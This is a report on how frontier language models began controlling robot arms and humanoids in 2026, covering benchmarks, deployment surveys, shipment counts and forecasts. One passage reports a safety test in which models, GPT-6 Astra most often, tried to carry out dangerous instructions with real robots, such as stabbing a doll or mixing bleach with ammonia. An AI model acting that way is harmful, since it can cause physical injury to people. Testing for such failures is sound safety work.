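OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's study. Soon afterwards, Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that costs about $150. Astra viewed each attempt through a camera and adjusted the next one, and by the last attempt the bridge was easy to recognise. Williams explains that Astra specifies the positions the gripper should move to, whereas with earlier language models a robot policy had mostly done this. Standard software (inverse kinematics) works out the joint angles.

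Some of the first success rates come from Robocurve, a start-up whose founders want to test robots as independent testers do language models. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Robocurve*, reports that Claude Fable 5 could already complete simple tasks with two arms, sometimes better than MolmoAct2, a newer version of the VLA in Anthropic's study. According to 机器之心, GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that a run in the same series of tests cost $0.94 with Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1, and that neither model could do the tasks that needed fine precision.

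The models are also improving quickly on a harder set of tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) covers Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. With 480 trials per model, the difference of over 20 points is too large to be explained by chance.

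How a model controls the arm still makes a big difference. The data company Toloka tested GPT-6 Astra on another two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests when it worked from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. When Astra chose from a list of preset movements using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time, even on the easier test. High-level commands helped in Anthropic's study because a trained policy carried them out and could adjust to visual input. Preset movements can't adjust, so the model can't correct a grasp that is slightly off.

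In simulation, language models have overtaken some specialised policies. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) cites an NVIDIA study in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, against 51.0% for the specialised models on the same leaderboard. According to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, wrote that switching to Astra had taken all the benchmarks his laboratory ran to about 99% overnight. However, a newer version of Astra still failed more than half of its attempts on Ember-0, with real string, cloth and tools.

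In RoboColiseum, another simulated test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, effectively a tie. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding. But all four language models lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at opening doors, pouring and other tasks that need a long, smooth movement. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after someone told it to hold the handles.

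In the same test, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% when the models received no report of how far each movement had missed its target, and the average time per task rose from 32.5 to 58 minutes. Even with these reports, the full system took nearly two minutes per planning decision, including movement time. That speed might be acceptable for loading a dishwasher overnight, but a VLA could make hundreds of attempts in the same time.

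### A simulated humanoid in November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the newest whole-body test. Each model controlled a simulated G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. It had five practice episodes per task, during which it could write notes and code. It kept only those files for the ten test scenes, which had new rooms, lighting and layouts.

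GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 53.7. These scores include partial credit. Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable 43 and Sol 41. Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but Fable and Sol are too close to rank.

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Together, the models placed only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

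The results don't closely follow the division between tabletop and whole-body tasks. The models could walk to a goal, which needs the whole body, but couldn't pick up a plate from a table and set it in a rack, which depends far more on grasping than on walking. Cloth and thin dishes seem to be the difficulty, as they were for the arms. The humanoid in *HumanoidExo* loaded a washing machine in 80% of trials after 200 demonstrations. That was a real robot with a different set-up, but the result gives some idea of what demonstrations teach that five practice episodes don't.

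In July, no model managed to get a collapsed robot up with motor commands. That test is different from walking to a goal and much harder, so the navigation result also doesn't mean that a language model can now balance a humanoid by itself.

### Michael's argument that frontier models could bypass robotics scaling

In *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, Amelia Michael argued in August 2026 that frontier language models could change robotics suddenly. The argument starts from the observation that the two fields were so separate that a new frontier model rarely led to a better robot. Robot policies contain a language model, but usually a small one, such as the three-billion-parameter model in π0. Once that model can identify the objects on a table and understand the instruction, a more capable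 one adds little, because the hard part is the movement.

Michael thinks this could change once frontier models pass some threshold of ability. They might control robots, most likely by making the decisions while VLAs or simpler controllers handle the movement. They might also help researchers train better robot policies by building simulators that model friction accurately, inferring the actions missing from existing video, or inventing new training methods. These approaches might not need much new robot data, in which case curves that relate robot performance to hours of data, like those from EgoScale and λ0, could badly underestimate how fast robots will improve.

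GPT-6 Astra came out less than three weeks later, and roboticists reacted to it in a way they hadn't to earlier releases. This supports the first route. Playground, which ranks robot policies by combining many benchmarks, tested that route more carefully in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). It compared 21 language models and found that those with better coding scores were usually better at controlling robots (a rank correlation of 0.81). This is what one would expect if Michael's argument is right, since making a model better at coding doesn't require collecting robot data.

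Coding scores predict the newest models' ratings less well. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, Claude Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was close to its prediction. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival by ten, so Astra's odds were about nine times those predicted. Playground suspects that some laboratories now train their models specifically to use robots, though its data can't confirm this. If it is right, part of the recent jump came from deliberate work on robotics, and the next frontier model won't necessarily make another jump without similar work.

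*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved its robotics researchers onto other teams in November 2026. This could mean that OpenAI expects general progress to be enough, or that it wants people who understand robots to work on its main models.

There is less evidence for the second route, better training. One researcher gave GPT-6 Astra recordings of a real robot, and it calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and produced a simulation in which the movements could be replayed, 机器之心 reports. This could save engineers a lot of work. But Michael's argument depends on policies learning in such simulations and then succeeding on real robots, which a replay doesn't test. In Anthropic's study, models that could design their own training never produced a controller that stood the G1 up. However, they had only four hours and, by default, at most 32 parallel simulations,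 while Luo and colleagues used over half a million for SONIC.

Michael also acknowledges that the necessary data may not exist yet, and that coding agents, despite their use elsewhere, hadn't dramatically sped up robotics. Ordinary VLA training might also reach human-level skill first, which would make the question less important.

Waddle Labs was one of the few companies Michael found that stood to benefit directly from better frontier models. Its agents split a goal into steps, write programs for a robot arm, call VLAs where needed and check the outcome. According to Extruct AI, a company database, it takes about 20 minutes to get a working policy. That is a small fraction of the time needed to collect data and train a policy, but it doesn't measure how often the policy works.

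### Isola's argument about existing robots

MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola is more interested in how widely robot skills could spread than in how good they could get. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) compares a language model in the cloud to a puppeteer. Most robots today run a policy that engineers have fitted to one kind of body, so each new type of robot takes more work. A model in the cloud isn't tied to one body, so a robot that can send its camera images over the internet and accept commands could become more capable through a software update, without new sensors or processors.

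The tests support one part of this argument, that a single model can control different robot bodies. GPT-6 Astra has controlled a cheap hobby arm and several kinds of two-armed robot. According to 徐, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing said that a GPT model got a robot to pick out paints, change colours and wash brushes without any training by the company.

However, each of these robots already had software to turn a position or a walking command into joint movements. Such software is routine for arms, and Berman and colleagues note that pretrained gaits are available for most commercial four-legged robots. A humanoid also needs a whole-body controller that fits its body. Cloud models are therefore likely to spread first to arms and wheeled or four-legged robots. They could also spread quickly to humanoids, but only those whose makers have already solved balance.

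Isola expects latency and reliability to improve but accepts that both are problems now. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would still need a small local model in case the connection drops. An arm can stop and wait for the network to return, but a humanoid carrying a box on a staircase has to respond sensibly right away.

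Failures also raise the price. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a completed task is

$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model finished one in ten. Playground puts each completed task at about $115 and 30 minutes, or roughly $11.50 and three minutes per attempt. If nine in ten attempts succeeded at the same price per attempt, each completed task would cost about $13. Better reliability would therefore lower the price more than cheaper computing would, at least until most attempts succeed. Toropov's simpler episodes cost about $5 each.

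O'Shei summarises a different objection to relying on general models, raised by Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT. Tedrake argues that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about their own sites that general datasets can't reproduce. The objection seems strongest for jobs that repeat thousands of times a day, where a specialised policy can reach a success rate far higher than any in these tests. It is weaker for odd jobs that come up once a month, since nobody would collect data for those.

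As the ability to control robots spreads, so does the ability to cause harm with them. Isola warns that hackers could exploit the connection between robot and model, and Robocurve has tested how models respond when users themselves ask for harm. It gave a real two-armed robot five dangerous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll and mixing bleach with ammonia, 20 times each. 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to comply in 97% of trials and carried out the harmful act in about 60%. Claude Fable 5.1 refused in 20% of trials and completed the harmful act in 34%. MolmoAct2 never refused but completed only 6%, usually because it wasn't skilled enough.

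## Surveys of what robots can do and records of where they work

Trials of a few chores cover only a small part of what people might want a robot to do. Rivière and Denain surveyed a much wider range of work for Epoch AI in February 2026, while sales figures and factory reports show which robots people will pay for. Both kinds of evidence depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, because independent testing is expensive. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that testers need either large-scale simulation or real robots, with someone to reset the scene after each real-robot attempt.

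### Epoch AI's ratings of 14 tasks

The survey covers five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three navigation tasks. For each, Rivière and Denain looked for evidence on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new places and objects. They excluded scripted and remote-controlled robots. They gave each task one of five ratings, based on the robot that performed it best.

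| Rating | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment (2 tasks) | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |
| Pilot deployment (2) | Real use in a limited area or role | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory (3) | Robots have shown most of the required abilities, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
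| Significant limits in the laboratory (5) | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research (2) | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Rivière and Denain conclude that robots can work autonomously where the environment is controlled or tolerates small errors. A warehouse owner, for example, can arrange the building around the robot. Navigation tolerates small errors because a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course and still arrive, but the same error would make its hand miss a glass it was reaching for.

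Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes self-driving cars as a notable exception to the trouble robots have in unstructured places, since they already operate on a mass scale. City streets are not controlled, and they leave little room for error at driving speed. The difference may have more to do with contact than with how controlled the setting is. A car only has to touch the road, while a robot that cooks or cleans has to touch things constantly.

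Robots in the two highest rating categories mostly either move around or handle objects, but not both. Whole-body tasks such as tidying a bedroom, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the rubbish require both, and none of these four had got beyond the laboratory.

The survey treats speed as a smaller problem than transfer. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. If a robot is k times slower than a person who works eight hours, then

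$$\frac{\text{robot's daily output}}{\text{person's daily output}} = \frac{20}{8k} = \frac{2.5}{k}$$

If the robot is three times slower than a person, it still does 83% of the person's daily work because it works longer hours, but if it is ten times slower, it does only 25%.

### Warehouse picking, laundry and cooking

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, takes items from storage pods and stows them in compartments at close to human speed. It can handle books, bottles and bags of sweets. If it can't handle an item, it calls for a person, so a failure usually causes only a short delay. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. An employee has to bring it to the right place first. In both cases, the objects vary but the surroundings and the job hardly change.

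Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%, but their figures come from interviews with roboticists, not published records. At an assumed 200 picks an hour, a robot with 99% reliability needs help twice an hour, while one with 99.9% needs it once every five hours, so one person could look after ten times as many of the more reliable robots.

Laundry is harder. DYNA Robotics, whose system folded the 850 napkins, also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check. It averaged about 2,200 towels a day, more than two and a half times the pace of the napkin run, but the towels were simple and uniform. Physical Intelligence has handled more variety, with 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items like jeans. Its π0.6 model also folded 50 items it had not seen before in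 a new home. A household robot would need to run as long as DYNA's and handle as much variety as Physical Intelligence's, and as of February no company had sold a service that did both.

Robots have shown individual cooking skills, such as making a peanut butter sandwich or an omelette. Professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, use a system called Zippy to cook meat on a griddle. It works at roughly 60% of human speed, and people peel and cut the ingredients first. Burnt food can't be rescued, and a robot near a hot stove can do serious harm.

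Cooking's low rating also reflects a demanding definition. The robot has to prepare a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each. Furniture assembly has the same rating, but Rivière and Denain acknowledge that robots had done more cooking and that cooking had to meet a higher standard. Grilling meat that someone had already prepared would rank much higher.

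### Which ratings may be out of date

Judgements about robots go out of date quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" robots that have only cameras and simple grippers. He had thought that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots learned both from visual demonstrations. Their average reliability across the challenges was only around 52%, though, and the company didn't show them opening other locks.

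The evidence that robots can transfer their laundry and tidying skills is now better, mainly because of Figure's trial of Helix 2.5. A 56% success rate is still too low for most paid work, so the label "validated in the laboratory" seems about right for both tasks.

The survey's view of language models is more out of date. Rivière and Denain expected general-purpose models to help with the thinking parts of a job, such as deciding where objects belong. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was directing a pair of arms itself, although it failed more often than it succeeded. This matters most for cooking and furniture assembly, because both require a robot to do something it hasn't trained on. No system in the survey had tried to learn a recipe from a few examples, whereas GEN-1.5 can now attempt short, simple tasks after one demonstration. Cooking a complete meal is a much longer task, so the early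 research rating may still hold, but one of the reasons for it is weaker.

Companies also make bolder claims about transfer than they did in February. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces Dream-1, a world action model that the company says can control robots it has never seen, in new places and on new tasks, starting at $3 an hour. The claim covers new versions of a familiar design, robots with two arms and parallel grippers, and has no direct bearing on humanoids that have to balance.

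Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported in April that robots failed about 88% of household tasks, citing the AI Index. Five months later, Figure's robot failed 44% of its attempts, but that test covered only three chores it had trained on, so comparing it with the broader average doesn't show that the failure rate halved.

### How many humanoids companies ship

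Sales have grown much faster than the evidence of useful work. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000. In all of 2025, Counterpoint counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*).

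Other firms get different totals. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two of them, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a third.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | ChinaTechNews |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Counterpoint Research |
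| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Koetsier |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone | ChinaTechNews |

The highest count is more than 50% above the lowest. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026), many of these estimates rely on the companies' own figures. Definitions may differ too, since some makers that Counterpoint includes also sell two-armed robots on wheels. All four counts still indicate that shipments are rising very fast.

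Companies' plans are less reliable than their shipment figures. AgiBot, the Chinese company that shipped the most humanoids in the first half of the year (about 9,700), said in July that it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026. By September it had built 20,000 in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). To reach even the low end of its target, it would have to ship at least another 20,000 by the end of December.

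Shipments are also a poor measure of ability. AgiBot and Unitree made about three-quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint's first-half count. Fortune (2026) reports that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. Yet Figure ran the trial in 30 homes.

### Who buys them and for what

Most humanoids don't do physical work for their buyers. In Counterpoint Research's count for the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. About 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses took about 4,000 of the 22,000 humanoids. In April, IDC (2026) similarly found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments.

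Current humanoids are well suited to shows because a dancing robot doesn't need to find or grasp anything. Buyers often rent the robots for live performances, so one machine can appear at many events. Robots bought for data production mostly record training demonstrations, so these purchases reflect companies' hopes for future robots more than what present ones can do.

The service category is harder to interpret because it could include robots that need very different abilities, such as one that fetches medicine and one that greets visitors. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. At a theme park in Zhuhai, an AgiBot robot demonstrates the tea ceremony, which could count as service or entertainment. Galbot, another Chinese maker, has put its robots in pharmacies.

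This ambiguity may explain a large disagreement between two market research firms. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at over 70% of shipments in the same half-year, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing, warehousing and service add up to only about 37%. One analyst might classify a rental company's robot dancing in a shopping centre as commercial, while another might classify it as entertainment. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging how much physical work humanoids do.

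Manufacturing and warehousing account for a larger share of humanoid revenue than of shipments. They brought in 23% of sales revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. They made up only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, even after their share of shipments had risen. Robots for factories and warehouses probably cost more on average than the small humanoids that perform on stage.

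Shipment counts also don't show who controls the robots after delivery. Loki Robotics ran wheeled cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but Rivière and Denain note that people had to take over remotely in many unusual situations. Remote operation can still be a good business if one person can supervise many robots. If each robot needs its own operator, it hasn't replaced any labour, although it may have moved the worker somewhere safer or cheaper.

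### Robots that do paid physical work

Agility Robotics' Digit has one of the clearest work records of any humanoid. It has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO under a paid contract, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). That total is modest, since a single robot moving one tote a minute would reach 100,000 in about 1,700 hours, or a little over 200 eight-hour shifts. To judge Digit's productivity, a buyer would also need the number of robots, the hours they worked and how often people had to help.

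AgiBot's robots separate good products from faulty ones on a factory line. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) repeats the company's claim of a 100% success rate. That figure measures how well the robots tell products apart, so it could be accurate even if they sometimes drop things or stop. Setup times are more informative. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks. This makes expansion much cheaper for a factory with many identical workstations, though it doesn't show how long setup would take for a new job.

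The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors are on flexible cables, which have long been difficult for robots to handle. If the claim is accurate, this is one of the more impressive results in the survey, although the task stays the same all day and CATL controls the workplace.

Companies have little reason to publish how often their robots fail, and Figure was unusual in reporting 183 failures in 420 trials. Even a confirmed deployment may not last. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay as a new system of coordinated robot arms for Amazon's warehouses. Amazon had stopped using it by 25 February 2026, four months later, but planned to keep using the technology behind it.

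Amazon's newer robot model, FAR-1, reportedly runs on about 500 robots. Amazon's own evaluations put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026). Better scores on visual tasks don't necessarily mean a robot moves more packages. Five hundred robots would be about 0.05% of Amazon's fleet, which has over a million machines, most of them with limited autonomy. That is still a large number for robot learning, where many results come from a single robot.

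### Whether the work needs a humanoid

Most of the commercial value so far comes from robots that don't look like people. Vulcan is a fixed arm, and delivery robots have wheels or rotors. The household robots that sell in large numbers are vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, a market of about $10 billion. Staples Canada replaced conveyors with robots in a warehouse that handles nearly half of its online orders nationwide. Rivière and Denain write that the humanoid shape is rarely the best one for industrial work.

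Better AI can also make simpler machines more useful. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon introduced a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational instructions, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses. Warehouse operators that can add language understanding to wheeled robots have less reason to buy humanoids.

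A stronger version of this objection questions the value of dexterity itself. Manufacturers have spent decades dividing work into narrow physical steps for machines and tasks that need human judgement. On this view, few jobs remain in which better robot hands would make a large difference. Rivière and Denain contrast this with the possibility that cheaper, more general robots would let small firms automate when they can't afford a custom assembly line. The second view seems more plausible for workshops that make many products in small numbers, since a single-purpose machine would sit idle for most of the year.

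The case for whole-body robots is strongest in places that people can't rearrange to suit a machine. A home changes every day, and its owner won't want to retrain a robot after buying new pans. Construction sites also change constantly, and the US is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers. But wheeled robots like the R1 can also bend and reach, so legs have an advantage only where there are stairs, rubble or gaps too narrow for a wheeled base.

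Some of the most valuable household jobs are also among the hardest. Shao (2026) reports in *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’* that Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics wants a robot that could help his 85-year-old father into bed. Such a robot would have to bend, support a person's weight and control its force while keeping its balance, and a mistake could injure someone. Jonathan Hurst, whose company makes the Digit robot, estimates that robots are 20 to 30 years from doing even household chores.

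Rivière and Denain estimate that many households would pay around $20,000 for a robot that could do laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability. A professional cleaner in the US costs about $175 a visit, so a $20,000 robot that replaced a weekly visit would pay for itself in a little over two years. At $130,000, the price the survey lists for Figure's humanoid, it would take about 14 years, not counting repairs and electricity.

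## Forecasts of general-purpose robots and the arguments behind them

Forecasters who follow the same robots disagree by decades about when general-purpose robots will arrive, but they are often forecasting different events. Getting one to work in a laboratory, selling them to households, and having ten million at work could happen many years apart.

### Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks started building humanoids at MIT in 1992. Companies he founded have delivered thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories and put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he called two of the robotics predictions correct 18 months early because he saw no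 real progress towards either event.

| What a robot would do | No earlier than | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a package from a vehicle to just inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
| Help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, and really much further away |
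| Get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product, 2035 as an affordable one | Open, but the product dates look too early |
| Have dexterous hands that anyone can buy | 2030 (and, he hoped, by 2040) | Open |

"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every event would also have a perfect score. So the record shows that Brooks hasn't underestimated robots so far, but it gives little indication of how long after 2030 a home robot will arrive. He admits that one physical technology did surprise him, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years.

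In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks explains why he expects robots to take so long. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Widespread use takes another 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of widespread use. He heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a German motorway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had a licence for only about 4,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco.

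In March 2025, Brooks added a forecast for humanoids in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects robot hands in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to stand near unless someone invents new mechanical systems. A factory robot has a red button that cuts the power to its motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Lighter robots do less damage, but they can't carry much or hold up an elderly person.

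In January 2026, Brooks listed twelve reasons to doubt humanoid makers' promises, some of which were overstated or are now outdated. He wrote that the robots had done no practical work and couldn't get up after a fall. But Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes for a paying customer, and researchers have taught a real humanoid to stand up from the ground. His complaint that robots can't physically support elderly people is still correct. In mid-2026, he also dismissed the homes in company videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. About two months later, Figure ran a trial in 30 real homes, which partly addresses that objection, although none of the three chores involved stairs.

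### Levine's estimate

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor who co-founded Physical Intelligence, is much more optimistic. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), Patel asked him when a robot would be able to run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine said probably in less than ten years. When Patel pressed him for a median, he chose five years, or about 2030. The robot he has in mind would take one set of instructions (dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays) and follow them for six months or a year. He wouldn't estimate what share of all physical work robots could do by then.

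Levine expects progress to speed up once robots are useful enough for people to want them, because the robots' work will then produce data that improves them. He hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing something people wanted, for real customers. The two years end in September 2027. DYNA's towel folding arguably met this goal early, but Levine's own company still had no revenue in October 2026.

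Patel objected that Google had started its self-driving car project in 2009 and that such cars were only now coming into use. Levine replied that computer vision was poor in 2009, and that language models now supply common sense, such as knowing what might happen on a slippery floor. He added that robots can learn from their mistakes more safely than cars can. A robot that folds a shirt badly can see the problem and try again. This last argument works better for a robot at a table than for one that walks, since a fall is harder to recover from than a badly folded shirt.

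Levine also accepts that nobody knows how much data a housekeeping robot would need. His forecast assumes that researchers can, with some luck, combine existing ideas. He has a financial interest in people believing the forecast.

### *Android Dreams*

*Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario by a former employee of both Tesla's Optimus humanoid project and DYNA, forecasts that AI-controlled robots will make up half of world GDP by 2045. In the scenario, cheap robots with grippers take over narrow jobs until about 2030, such as sorting packages and folding towels, which they learn from teleoperation. Between 2027 and 2032, humanoids learn factory, farm and construction work from videos of people, one job at a time. Robots that can start work in a new place straight away arrive only after 2031, when an AI company builds one from video-prediction models, and homes are the last places where robots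 are adopted.

Parts of the scenario are happening earlier than it forecast. Figure was already collecting human video on a huge scale in September 2026, and MotionWAM had built a humanoid policy on a video-prediction model, though the policy needed demonstrations of every task. The scenario expects package sorting to be the first job automated, in 2026, but progress there looked slower. Rivière and Denain still rated it as a laboratory achievement in February.

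The forecast for 2045 is much less certain because it depends on several breakthroughs, including long-term memory for AI models in 2029. If four such steps each had an independent 70% chance of happening on time, the chance that all four would is only 24%. The scenario also has robots going from their first job to producing half of world GDP in about 20 years. According to Brooks, no technology has reshaped the economy that fast.

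### Tesla's targets

Tesla's forecasts for Optimus have a poor record. In April 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected the robots to be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and to start reaching other companies in 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that by July he had moved these dates to 2025 and 2026. In early 2025, he forecast about 10,000 robots that year, with around 1,000 doing productive work. According to Electrek, Musk admitted in January 2026 that Tesla was using only several hundred robots, for learning, and that none were doing useful work.

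Tesla had aimed to make 50,000 Optimus robots in 2026. *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025) reports that Musk instead hoped to start mass production by the end of that year. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported Musk's new estimate that Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (*Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*).

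Tesla now expects to deliver the first Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. In the two and a half years after Musk's April 2024 forecast, Tesla moved the delivery date back by two to three years, so by its own estimates delivery was no closer. The latest forecast is better supported, because the company has installed most of a production line for a million robots a year. But Musk says the robot's hands, AI and durability still need work, and a production line doesn't solve those problems.

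Other companies' forecasts differ widely. Brooks writes that the chief executive of one humanoid maker expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, while makers worldwide shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The head of a company known for its backflipping robots said in August 2026 that robots were still years from a "ChatGPT moment", according to Fortune's *Home robots*. Makers have an incentive to exaggerate, so their cautious statements deserve more weight than their bold ones.

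### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, runs a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI and has several older ones. Questions such as *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* and *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) yield specific dates, but few people answer them.

| Event | Estimate | Forecasters | When they gave it |
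|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on sale can build a PC on their own | August 2030 | 19 | June 2026 |
| Someone develops a reliable, general household robot | August 2032 (range April 2029 to June 2038) | 53 | October 2025 |
| General-purpose robots can build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 | December 2026 |
| A robot on sale can safely change a baby's nappy without help | July 2041 | 18 | October 2025 |

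The forecasts have robots building houses nine years before they change nappies. Different requirements may partly explain the gap, since the nappy-changing robot has to be safe enough to sell to the public, while the house-building robots only have to be able to do the work. Few people may have made both forecasts, which could also contribute.

Forecasts can change a lot within a year. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a reliable household robot a 67% chance of arriving before 2030 in January 2025, but only 49% by December (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*). Metaculus forecasters estimated the chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030. Their estimate rose from 45% in October 2025, as listed beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*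 (2024), to 74% on Metaculus by July 2026. Falling prices can raise this second forecast even if robots become no more reliable.

### Does whole-body progress mean general-purpose robots are close?

The optimistic case has four premises: simulation solved movement quickly, tabletop skills partly transfer to whole-body tasks, human data keeps improving robots, and AI will speed up robotics research. There is good evidence for a weaker version of each premise, but not for the version optimists need.

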